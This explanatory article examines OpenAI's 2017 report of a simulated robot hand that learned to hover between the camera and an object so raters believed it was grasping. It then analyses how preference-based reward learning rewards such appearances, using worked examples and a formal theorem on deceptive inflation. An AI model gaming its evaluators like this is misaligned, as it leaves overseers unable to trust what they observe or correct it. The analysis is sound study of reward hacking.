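# The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp (OpenAI, 2017)

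## What was reported in 2017

In June 2017 OpenAI, an AI research laboratory, reported that a robot in training to grasp objects had instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The robot learned from people who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, rather than from a written goal, and the fake grasp looked real on video. The first-hand account is one paragraph and one animation in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

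The robot was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, receives an observation, such as a camera image or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and responds with an action, such as twisting a joint. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network. The agent also receives a numerical reward at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's settings to increase the total reward. Only the reward defines the task, so if it is high for the wrong behaviour, the algorithm will train the agent to do the wrong thing, perhaps very reliably.

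For some tasks the reward is easy to write. Dario Amodei, who was then a safety researcher at OpenAI and co-wrote the blog post, gave chess and Go as examples in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He said the play is very complicated, but a short script can check who won. Most of what people do in real life can't be checked this way.

Grasping is harder to specify as a reward than it looks. If the reward is high when the hand is near the object, a hand that hovers beside the object scores as well as one that holds it. A reward for contact can be earned by pushing the object along the table, and a reward for the object's height can be earned by flicking it into the air. An engineer can add more terms (fingers on opposite sides, an object that moves when the hand moves), but each term needs a measurement and a weight, and either could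 be slightly wrong. A person with a good view of the scene can usually tell at a glance whether the hand is holding the object. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him that July, makes the general point that people may know what a good solution would be without knowing how to code it as a reward.

In OpenAI's own example, the team spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The reward multiplies a term for backward roll by a factor that includes the robot's height (weighted 0.3), joint effort (0.1) and backward slide (0.05). It worked, but OpenAI called the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained with less than an hour of human feedback.

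### Learning the reward from comparisons

The method behind that second backflip comes from a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written reward with a learned one. Researchers now call this family of methods reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and developers of chatbots use it widely. In the 2017 version three processes run at the same time:

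1. The policy acts in the simulated environment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward, where the reward at each step is the output of a second neural network, the reward predictor.
2. The system takes pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a rater. The rater marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
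3. Ordinary supervised learning fits the reward predictor to all the choices that the raters have made so far.

Clips of the policy's behaviour go to the raters, their choices go to the reward predictor, and the updated predictor goes back to the policy. These steps run asynchronously. The policy therefore trains almost entirely on the predictor's estimate of what a rater would prefer, and raters see well under 1% of what the agent does.

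To fit the predictor, one needs a link between a number for each step and a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, are sequences of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, where $t$ is the step number and the superscript identifies the clip. The expression $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2. The reward predictor $\hat{r}$ gives a number for each pair of observation and action. The sum adds these numbers over a clip, and the exponential function $\exp$ makes each total positive. A hat marks an estimate, so $\hat{P}$ is the probability, according to the predictor,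 that the rater will choose clip 1.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. It gives 50% if they are equal, about 73% if clip 1 is ahead by 1, and about 95% if clip 1 is ahead by 3. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

Fitting means choosing the $\hat{r}$ that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. In symbols, it minimises

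$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \left( \mu_1 \log \hat{P}_1 + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}_2 \right)$$

where $\hat{P}_1$ is the probability that the formula above gives for the rater choosing clip 1, and $\hat{P}_2 = 1 - \hat{P}_1$ is the probability for clip 2. The sum runs over every recorded comparison, and the weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ encode the answer. The clip that the rater chose gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0, or each gets a half after a tie, so a tie pushes the two totals towards equality. The system throws away the pairs that a rater marks "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from ever going above 95%.

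The system trained several predictors (three in most experiments) and showed raters the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, rather than random pairs. This method was crude, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

Raters watched videos, while the predictor received the observation and the action, and in the paper's robotics tasks its inputs were numerical features of the simulated body rather than pictures. The researchers removed those tasks' standard penalty on large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints, because a person watching a video can't see torque. They also told raters of the robotics tasks to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," which is sensible advice if the clip shows what matters.

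The training required little human time. For the eight standard robotics tasks, the team collected 700 comparisons each, and the resulting policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward, though the results with human raters come from a single run per task. The backflip took 900 comparisons. OpenAI reported that the agent experienced about 70 hours of simulated time during backflip training, while 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of footage. Raters spent an average of 3 to 5 seconds on each comparison. Most raters were contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm and worked from a sentence or two of instructions, but the researchers supplied the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours.

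### The paragraph about the robot

OpenAI published its post on 13 June 2017, under the names of Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray. The robot appears near the end, under the heading "Challenges". OpenAI first concedes that the algorithm can do no better than the evaluator's intuition about which behaviours look correct, so a person who doesn't understand the task may give less helpful feedback. It then adds that in some domains the system can produce policies that "trick the evaluators". For example, a robot that was supposed to grasp items instead placed its manipulator, or hand, between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The team addressed this by adding thick white lines as visual cues to make it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth.

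That is the entire report. The intended task was grasping, and the manipulator ended up between the camera and the object. OpenAI thought this had fooled the evaluators, and attributed the problem to the difficulty of judging depth from a single flat image. Some commonly repeated details are not in the passage. OpenAI wrote only "a robot", but we can infer that it was simulated because the team describes its tests elsewhere in the post as covering simulated robotics and Atari games. Later retellings often place the hand in front of a ball, but OpenAI wrote only "items" and "the object".

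OpenAI describes the animation in two conflicting ways. It introduces the animation with the words "as shown below", as a picture of the fake grasp, but the sentence underneath mentions the white lines "in the above animation", which were added as the repair. Perhaps the team took a policy that had learned without the lines and filmed it again with the lines in place, which is easy in a simulator. Perhaps the fake grasp occurred in a run that already had some lines, or the animation shows a later, repaired run and "as shown below" is loose wording. Refilming fits both sentences best, but it is a guess. There is no second animation, so readers cannot compare a failure without the lines to a success with them. The evidence that the lines worked is OpenAI's statement that it "addressed this particular problem".

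### The paper and the companion post

The grasping robot does not appear in the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. The paper's eight robotics tasks, including the instructions for raters in the appendix, involve hopping, walking, swimming, running, balancing poles and reaching. The reaching task is the closest to grasping, but it only requires moving a green dot on a robot arm as close as possible to a red dot, without picking anything up. The new behaviours are a backflip, a two-legged runner moving along on one leg, and a car in a racing game keeping level with the others. The main text of the version published in December 2017 at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, covers the same tasks and also has no grasping experiment.

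So the paper has no learning curves, comparison runs or query counts for the grasping robot. Its closest example of a failure on the raters' side is the Atari game Qbert, where the agent trained on human feedback could not get past the first level. The paper suggests that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate. In that case, the raters' poor view of the game led to poor play, which was visible in the score. The grasping robot's failure was harder to notice because it looked like success.

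DeepMind published its own post about the project, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a day before OpenAI's. It shows a different failure, in which an agent plays endless rallies in Pong after the human feedback stops too early. The post presents the steady flow of comparisons as a safety feature, since it lets a person "spot and correct any undesired behaviours". OpenAI's robot is a direct counterexample to the "any", because the raters apparently couldn't see from the camera's position that the hand wasn't grasping the object, and so couldn't correct it.

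Statements by the participants in the following weeks add little. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, a press report on the release, quotes the post on the evaluator's intuition but ends the quotation just before the robot is mentioned. Amodei told the reporter that results so far were limited to very simple environments, and that raters might one day give richer feedback, in words or by pointing at the part of the screen that shows good behaviour. He wanted to save human time, but letting a rater point at the gap between hand and object would also have been useful here. In the interview with Wiblin, he called the method a bit of progress on one safety problem and mentioned among the problems still open that "you don't want AI systems tricking you". He gave no example, and may have been thinking of the robot or of the worry in general.

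### Undocumented details

OpenAI's account omits much of the information needed to explain the fake grasp. The paper supports some guesses, assuming the team trained the grasping robot much as it trained the others.

- The number of comparisons. The paper's robotics experiments with human raters used between 700 and 900, so several hundred is a fair guess. A fake grasp that survived thousands of comparisons would be a more serious matter than one that appeared after fifty.
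- The identity of the raters. They may have been contractors with two sentences of instructions, or the researchers themselves, as with the backflip. If it was the researchers, then people who understood the algorithm perfectly well were fooled too. Ray signed the post but is not an author of the paper, which may mean that the grasping work was a separate effort; OpenAI doesn't say who ran it.
- The instructions, and whether raters had a "can't tell" button. An honest "can't tell" from a rater who was unsure about depth would have kept the pair out of the data.
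- The inputs to the policy and to the reward predictor. In the paper's robotics tasks both worked from numerical features of the simulation. If the grasping robot followed that pattern, its policy may have received the exact position of the object while the raters had a flat picture. If it worked from camera images instead, the policy was perhaps no better placed to judge depth than the raters were. A good deal of later argument about what the robot "knew" depends on this, and the post contains nothing that would settle it.
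- The frequency of the behaviour. OpenAI wrote of "policies" and "some domains" in the plural and gave one example. The fake grasp could have been the end point of every run, or a phase that one run passed through on a particular afternoon.
- The discovery. Somebody realised that the hand wasn't holding the object, but the post names no one and gives no method. A view from a second camera would have shown it, and so would the object's coordinates in the simulator. If one of the raters noticed while comparing clips, then the clips were not as misleading as the story suggests.
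- The outcome of the repair. OpenAI gives no success rate for the robot after the white lines went in, and does not state that it ever learned to pick anything up.

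## How a fake grasp comes to be rewarded

OpenAI published too little to trace the fake grasp through an actual training run, but the training method is public. We can therefore work out how a mistake about depth could get from the picture the raters saw into the reward, and then into the policy. The distances, choice rates and success rates in the worked examples are illustrative, because OpenAI reported none.

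### One picture, many hand positions

A camera flattens a scene by dividing by distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point X metres to the side of the centre line and Z metres in front of the lens appears at sideways position X/Z in the picture. Heights shrink with distance in the same way. Suppose a ball lies at X = 0.20 m and Z = 2.0 m, and the robot's hand is at X = 0.15 m and Z = 1.5 m. Then

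$$\frac{0.20}{2.0} = \frac{0.15}{1.5} = 0.10$$

and the hand and the ball appear at the same sideways position, though they are about half a metre apart.

The same holds for every point on the straight line from the lens to the ball. Suppose the hand can move along one metre of that line, and only a 2 cm stretch at the ball allows a grasp. The positions that look like a grasp then cover 50 times the length of those that allow one. Early in training the policy moves the hand more or less at random, so it should produce an apparent grasp much sooner than a real one.

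A second camera, half a metre to the right of the first, would remove most of this ambiguity. In its picture, the ball appears at (0.20 − 0.50)/2.0 = −0.15 and the hand at (0.15 − 0.50)/1.5 = −0.23. A ball 8 cm wide is only 0.04 wide in that picture, so the gap is about two ball-widths and easy to see. The hand can line up with the ball in both pictures only if it is at the ball, where the two lines of sight cross. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, names the single camera perspective as the cause of the fake grasp. Its supplement cites OpenAI's blog post as the source, so this is an interpretation of the same paragraph and not independent evidence, but the geometry supports it.

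Vision researchers call a view that happens to hide depth an accidental viewpoint. *Visually perceived depth from single-dot circular trajectories* gives the example of a circular motion seen exactly from the side, which looks like motion along a straight line. A slightly different viewpoint usually reveals the depth, and people moving through a room change viewpoint all the time. A viewer relying on a fixed camera can't do this, while the hand is free to move into the one arrangement that hides the gap. If that arrangement earns reward, training will push the hand toward it.

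### Depth cues in a short clip

Besides position in the picture, a rater could use apparent size, shadows, motion, and whether the object moves with the hand.

An object of width W at depth Z appears W/Z wide. The 8 cm ball at 2.0 m therefore has an apparent width of 0.040, and at the hand's depth it would have 0.053, a third more. This only helps a rater who knows how big the ball is, since a 6 cm ball at 1.5 m also has an apparent width of 0.040. Even raters who could use size may give it little weight. In a control experiment in *Scene-relative object motion biases depth percepts*, six people using one eye judged an object's depth rather well from size alone. In the main experiment, the object also moved within the scene and the display simulated movement of the viewer. Subjects using one eye then put very little weight on size, and judged depth from the motion in the image as if the object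 were stationary. Raters watch the robot from a fixed camera, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that they use size just because it is visible on the screen.

Shadows can be more powerful. *Objects Versus Shadows as Influences on Perceived Object Motion* describes their profound effect on where an object seems to be and what path it seems to take. In *Activation of the Human MT Complex by Motion in Depth*, a moving shadow was enough to make a square appear to move towards and away from the viewer. The shadow was not optically precise, but no participant said the display felt unreal. So a shadow on the table could have shown raters where the hand was if the simulator drew one clearly, but OpenAI doesn't mention shadows.

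The most direct test of a grasp is to move the hand. If the hand lifts and the ball stays on the table, the rater can see that it missed. If the hand only hovers, the rater doesn't get this evidence, and a 1.5-second clip is too short to show whether the hand is pausing before a lift or will never lift. A rater who sees the whole attempt can more easily tell the difference.

Christiano and colleagues chose clip length largely to save the raters' time. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation, and beyond a certain length, the time per judgement grew in proportion to the length of the clip. So they tried to use the shortest clips in the proportional range. The predictor learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. Short clips are a reasonable choice for running and swimming, where almost any second and a half shows how well the robot is doing,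 but a short clip of grasping can leave out the decisive moment.

Reference lines help because they give the rater something to measure depth against. If the camera sits 0.6 m above a bare tabletop and points horizontally, a spot on the table at depth Z appears 0.6/Z below the centre of the picture, which is 0.40 for a spot 1.5 m away and 0.30 for one 2.0 m away. Height in the picture therefore indicates depth along the table, but a blank surface has no marks to read it from. Lines across the table at known distances provide those marks. The ball sits on the farther line, while the hand's shadow, with a light overhead, falls on the nearer one. Without a shadow, a viewer can tell less from the lines about a hand in mid-air, though they still help as it comes down to the table. OpenAI doesn't explain in its text how its thick white lines worked, so this is only one plausible explanation.

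### From choices to a reward

Raters may reward the first step towards a fake grasp without making a mistake. Christiano and colleagues told raters of the robotics tasks to pick the clip "in which better things happen". Early in training, neither clip is likely to contain a grasp, and a hand that has moved in front of the ball looks like progress compared with one waving at the edge of the table. Rewarding progress often helps. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the game's own score. In the grasping task, the same habit rewards the hand for lining up with the ball before anyone has seen it hold the ball.

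Suppose raters choose a fake grasp over a visible miss 90% of the time. Let P be the probability that the predictor's formula gives for preferring the fake. With the 10% allowance for random answers, half of which favour each clip, the predicted choice rate is 0.9P + 0.05. The best fit makes this equal to the observed rate:

$$0.9P + 0.05 = 0.90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{0.85}{0.90} \approx 0.944, \qquad \frac{P}{1-P} = 17$$

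In the Bradley-Terry model the odds equal the exponential of the reward gap, so odds of 17 give a gap of ln 17, or about 2.8. If we set the total reward for a visible miss at 0, a fake grasp has a total reward of 2.8. In practice regularisation, which discourages extreme fits, would probably lower this somewhat. Without the allowance for random answers, the odds would be 9 and the gap ln 9, or about 2.2. The allowance makes the fake's reward larger here because 10% of votes go against the fake and the predictor counts half of those as slips.

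If the comparisons also include clips of real grasps, and raters can't tell them from fakes, raters will choose a real grasp over a miss 90% of the time too, which puts its reward at 2.8 as well. When they compare a real grasp with a fake one, they will split evenly or call a tie, and either result sets the difference in reward to zero. A reward of 0 for a miss and 2.8 for any grasp, real or fake, is therefore consistent with all the comparisons.

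A predictor with access to the ball's exact coordinates could still reward a fake grasp. It would have enough information to tell real grasps from fake ones, but it is trained only to reproduce the raters' choices, which depend on where things appear in the picture. The reward that best fits those choices is one for lining up the hand and ball in the picture. With few labels, the predictor might happen to learn to reward the hand for being near the ball instead, since the two often go together, and this would favour real grasps. More comparisons involving convincing fakes would train the predictor to reward alignment in the picture instead.

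### Why the policy may settle on the fake

Equal rewards don't by themselves favour the fake. What favours it is that hovering is easier than grasping. A real grasp needs the right depth, the right finger positions and enough force to hold the object without knocking it away. Suppose that at some point in training the policy manages a convincing hover in 90% of attempts and a real grasp in 20%, and that every failure looks like a miss and earns 0. The expected rewards are

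$$0.9 \times 2.8 \approx 2.5 \quad\text{for hovering}, \qquad 0.2 \times 2.8 \approx 0.6 \quad\text{for grasping.}$$

The training algorithm makes actions more likely when they earn more than the policy's usual reward. Here it will strengthen hovering and weaken attempts to grasp. The policy then practises grasping less, so its success rate stays low. If it could grasp 90% of the time, training would favour neither behaviour, but reaching that rate takes practice, which the reward discourages. Christiano and colleagues added a small bonus for varied behaviour, which keeps some exploration going, but failed attempts still earn 0.

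A fake grasp may still earn more reward on average when raters can partly see the difference. If they choose the real grasp over the fake 70% of the time, the same calculation gives P = 0.72 and a gap of about 1.0, so a real grasp is worth 3.8 and a fake 2.8. At a 20% success rate, trying to grasp earns about 0.8 on average, still far below the 2.5 for hovering. It overtakes hovering only when it succeeds about two-thirds of the time. So a fake grasp wouldn't prove that raters were completely fooled. A policy can keep faking the grasp because raters are slightly too generous to the fake while real grasping is still hard.

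This also means the fake grasp could have been temporary. With more exploration or an easier object, the hand might have learned to grasp reliably and kept doing so.

### Errors that all raters share

The method has several defences against bad feedback, but they mostly protect against noise, meaning errors that differ from one answer to the next, whereas a misleading camera angle produces the same error every time.

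The allowance for random answers accounts for a rater who sometimes hits the wrong key, whatever the clips show. These errors largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. But if ten careful people look at the same flat picture and all mistakenly see a grasp, their errors don't cancel out, because they are all in the same direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple formula for this. Their subject is panels of automatic judges that score text, but the arithmetic applies to any group of evaluators. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. The variance, or spread, of the error in the average of J judges is

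$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 1, the error variance is 2 for one judge, 1.33 for the average of three, and 1.01 for the average of a hundred. Adding judges reduces the individual part but not the shared part. The expected disagreement between judges depends only on the individual error, u, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

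They also prove that the scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. Raising the assumed quality of some answers and lowering every judge's assumed error on them by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. In the robot's case, the raters would make the same choices whether the grasps were good and they judged them correctly or the grasps were misses and they all overrated them. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a second camera or the ball's coordinates in the simulator.

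The ensemble of three reward predictors in the 2017 method can't supply that evidence, because Christiano and colleagues trained each network on a random resample of the same comparisons. The networks differ where labels are scarce or conflicting, so the ensemble measures uncertainty about what raters will choose, not whether they are right. Once enough labels favour fakes over misses, all three networks will predict that preference. The system will then ask raters about other pairs, because it selects those on which the networks disagree. An observant rater may therefore get fewer chances to catch the fake.

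Query selection probably wasn't decisive either way. In a 2018 follow-up from the same two laboratories, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random clip selection and slowed training.

Later experiments with language models showed the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained groups of five reward models, which predict rewards for text, and optimised language models against each group's combined score. The groups were more robust than single models, especially when their members had separate initial training. But all the members shared some errors, which the language models exploited. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy, and too wordy when it was for general quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*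 (2026) used several language models to evaluate solutions to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the combined reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, as had happened with a single evaluator.

Optimisation makes a small shared error more serious. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. They show that, leaving aside any constant bias, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v describes the size of the averaged error. This assumes the errors don't have unusually heavy tails. With v = 1, the limit is about 2.1 for 10 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000. The limit applies to selection among finished candidates, and reinforcement learning is messier, but the effect is in the same direction. A hand moving at random will only occasionally stop on the line between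 the lens and the ball, while a trained policy can go there on every attempt.

More labels from the same view don't help either. Suppose raters favour the fake over a miss 90% of the time. With 100 comparisons, sampling error (one standard error either way) puts the fitted gap between about 2.3 and 3.8. With 10,000, it is between 2.8 and 2.9. The extra data makes the estimate of the raters' mistaken preference more precise. Checking the predictor on comparisons kept out of its training, as the 2017 method did with about 37% of the data for each network, would not expose the problem, because those labels contain the same mistake.

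### The endless rallies in Pong

The endless rallies in Pong came from a different kind of error. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. In that test, an automatic labeller answered every comparison correctly from the true game score, so there was no human error for the agent to exploit.

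The predictor was wrong because the agent had reached situations that the labels didn't cover. As an agent improves, it plays in new ways, and a predictor trained on early clips has to extrapolate. Early clips of a poor player probably show many lost points and few won ones, which would explain why the predictor learned to reward avoiding lost points but not scoring. Leike and colleagues add that the predictor can overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, and the agent then learns to seek them out.

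Continued feedback helps correct this kind of error. A rater who compares a clip of an endless rally with one in which the agent wins a point can see which is better. The rater's choice contradicts the predictor's estimate, so the next fit lowers the reward for the rally and the policy changes. For the fake grasp, the predictor gives a 90% probability that raters will favour the fake, and they favour it 90% of the time, so on average the new labels do not correct the predictor.

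Stopping the labels early could still make a fake grasp worse if raters learn to recognise it only after seeing many examples. In the robotics tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons fell by half after the first 2 million time steps, so a fake grasp that appeared late would get less frequent feedback. The timing doesn't matter, though, if raters never see the difference between a fake grasp and a real one.

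### Doubtful and invisible evidence

The paper's instructions to raters suggest that the researchers had run into the limits of what a clip can show. Raters were told to judge only what is visible, a rule that Ibarz and colleagues kept a year later. The rule makes answers more consistent because it stops raters from guessing what happened before or after the clip. But a rater who mistakes a fake grasp for a real one is still following the rule, because the clip appears to show a grasp.

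In the pendulum-balancing task, the pendulum could move off the side of the screen. Christiano and colleagues told raters to expect a lot of "can't tell" answers for this task, but also to rank a visible pendulum that had not fallen above one they could not see. Letting the pendulum leave the screen therefore counted against the policy, at least when the other clip showed it still upright. This rule works because raters can easily see that the pendulum is missing, whereas a flat picture of a hand in front of a ball looks complete to them.

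The "can't tell" button was a weak safeguard even when raters found a pair hard to judge. Suppose raters compare a fake grasp with a visible miss 100 times. They click "can't tell" 40 times, choose the fake 54 times and choose the miss 6 times. The system discards the 40 doubtful comparisons, so the fake wins 54 of the remaining 60, or 90%, and the fitted gap is 2.8 again. If the system recorded the doubtful comparisons as ties, the fake's share would be 74% and the gap about 1.2. If it counted them against the fake, in the spirit of the pendulum rule, the share would be 54% and the gap about 0.2.

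Counting doubt as failure would also penalise some real grasps, because raters would be unsure about those too. That might be useful, because the policy would then get more reward for making a grasp obvious, for instance by lifting the ball well clear of the table. The drawback is that it would penalise good behaviour that is hard to film.

Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties because of the same limitation. This was sensible for a benchmark, since the aim was to compare learning from raters with learning from a known reward, and a robot can run well even if its joints waste some energy. Contact between the fingers and the object is also hard to see, but researchers can't remove it from a grasping task, because grasping requires contact.

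### What the white lines change in the reward

The white lines changed the evidence available to raters, not the learning algorithm. If the lines let raters recognise a fake grasp as a miss, they choose between fakes and other misses at 50-50, which sets the fake's reward at 0. They still choose a real grasp over either 90% of the time. Hovering then earns 0 on average and trying to grasp earns 0.6, even at a 20% success rate, so training now favours the more difficult behaviour.

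Labels from before the repair could delay this. In the robotics tasks, the predictor fitted all the comparisons collected so far, whereas the Atari experiments kept only the latest 3,000. Suppose the database holds 300 old comparisons in which the fake beat a miss 90% of the time and 300 new ones in which it did so 50% of the time. The combined rate is 70%, which leaves the fake with a reward of about 1.0. Hovering still earns 0.9 on average, against 0.6 for grasping. Reversing the order would take either many more new comparisons or starting again without the old ones. OpenAI doesn't say which it used.

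The lines also show only depth, so they would not reveal whether a hand at the right distance was gripping the ball or just resting against it. To tell, raters would need to see the ball leave the table or have a reading from a contact sensor.

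## Feedback from partial observations: the formal account

A rater looking at a flat picture of a hand and a ball has to guess which scene produced it, and the feedback depends on the guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general mathematical model of this situation, called partial observability, in which raters see only part of the state that determines whether the task was done. The paper cites OpenAI's robot hand as an earlier, brief mention of the problem but doesn't analyse it, and its own examples come from software installation. The grasping numbers below illustrate the paper's definitions and are not results from the paper.

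### The rater's belief and the observation return

A state is a complete description of the scene at one step, including the positions of the fingers and the ball. An attempt at the task, s, is a sequence of states. Its return, G(s), is the total reward it would earn by the rater's own standards if the rater could see everything. The true value of a policy π, J(π), is the average of G over the attempts it produces.

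The rater sees only an observation of the attempt, o = O(s), such as a video from one camera. Several different attempts may give the same observation. The rater's belief B(s′ | o) is the probability that the rater assigns to attempt s′ after seeing o. These probabilities need not be accurate, or even reasonable. The rater then values the observation at its expected return under the belief:

$$V(o) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

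Choices between two observations follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values in place of the true returns:

$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[V(o) - V(o')]\right)}$$

The number β measures consistency. A rater with a large β almost always picks the observation with the higher value, while a rater with β near zero picks almost at random.

The observation return of an attempt, G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), is the value of what the attempt looks like. J_obs(π) is the average observation return over the policy's attempts, so it measures how good the policy looks to this rater, whereas J measures how good the policy is.

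Standard preference training maximises J_obs, although its designers want to maximise J. The choice formula can be inverted to calculate gaps in value from choice rates, so unlimited comparisons reveal every gap in V. This fixes V up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. The training method assumes that the raters saw everything, so it treats these values as true returns. The reward predictor therefore learns G_obs, which is then used to reward the policy. Lang and colleagues prove this for deterministic observations, meaning the same states always give the same observations. Their argument also covers direct preference optimisation, a later method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward predictor.

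### Two errors and a theorem

Raters can overrate or underrate an attempt. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

For any one attempt, at least one of these is zero. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Both averages can be positive, since some attempts may look better than they are and others worse.

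The two failure modes compare a policy π with a reference policy, which is normally the best policy by the true standard:

- Deceptive inflation: π has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: π has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

The first definition refers only to scores and errors, so a policy can meet it without intending to mislead. Whether "deceptive" is a fair word for such a policy is a separate question.

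Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification, the less familiar idea, with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on next steps, but spends the whole hour on the explanation. This leaves the advisor better informed about the student's efforts but makes worse use of the meeting.

Theorem 4.5 connects the definitions to training. If observations are deterministic, a policy π_obs that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to any policy π* that is best by J but not by J_obs.

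The proof is short. For every attempt, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, since whichever error is nonzero accounts for the whole difference. Averaging gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

for any policy. By assumption π_obs looks better than π* and is worse, so both of these brackets are positive:

$$[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)] + [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})] > 0$$

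(The proof in the paper's appendix prints the inequality between the two true values the wrong way round, but the argument needs it in this direction.) Substituting the identity and rearranging the terms turns this into

$$[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)] + [\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})] > 0$$

The two brackets have a positive sum, so at least one of them must be positive. If the first is positive, overestimation has gone up, and since J_obs has gone up too, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation has gone down, and since J has gone down too, this is overjustification.

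The theorem is mostly an accounting of the raters' errors. It does not estimate how often the two standards lead to different policies, but it shows that when they do, the loss must come with a change in those errors in one of two directions.

### The hand as a worked example

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the robot tries to grasp the ball, it succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise fails visibly, for instance by knocking the ball away. If it hovers, the picture always shows the hand overlapping the ball, just as it would in a real grasp. Raters who see this picture believe with probability 0.8 that it shows a real grasp.

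Raters then value the overlapping picture at 0.8, whatever caused it, and a visible failure at 0. Trying to grasp has a true value of 0.3 and an observed value of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Hovering has a true value of 0 and an observed value of 0.8.

With the same numbers, raters overrate each hover by 0.8. They underrate each real grasp by 0.2 because they aren't sure it is real. A robot that tries to grasp succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so its average underestimation error is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

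| Policy | True value J | Observed value J_obs | Overestimation Ē⁺ | Underestimation Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Hovering | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Training on these raters' choices favours hovering over trying. Hovering has a higher overestimation error (0.80 against 0) and a higher observed value (0.80 against 0.24), so it is deceptive inflation. It also has a lower underestimation error (0 against 0.06) and a lower true value (0 against 0.30), so it is overjustification too.

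This second result is odd, since a hovering hand does nothing extra to inform anyone. It has no underestimation error because it never achieves anything that raters could underrate. The definition of overjustification is therefore somewhat wider than the story about the PhD student suggests. The sizes of the two changes are more informative than their labels. Overestimation rises by 0.80 and underestimation falls by 0.06, so nearly all of the combined change is inflation.

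The example depends on the 30% success rate. If the robot could grasp on every attempt, both policies would have an observed value of 0.8, and the theorem wouldn't apply, because the best policy by the true standard would also be among the best by the raters' standard. At a 99% success rate, hovering would still have the higher observed value, but only by 0.008, a negligible difference in real training. The theorem is about the best available policies, so it doesn't cover a robot that settles on hovering before it has learned to grasp well.

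### Scepticism about the picture

More sceptical raters would not solve the problem. Suppose someone tells the raters that the robot sometimes fakes a grasp, and their belief that an apparent grasp is real drops from 0.8 to 0.2. They now value trying at 0.06 and hovering at 0.2. Hovering still looks more than three times as good, because the lower belief scales both values by the same factor. Only a belief of zero removes the preference, and then they give a real grasp no credit either.

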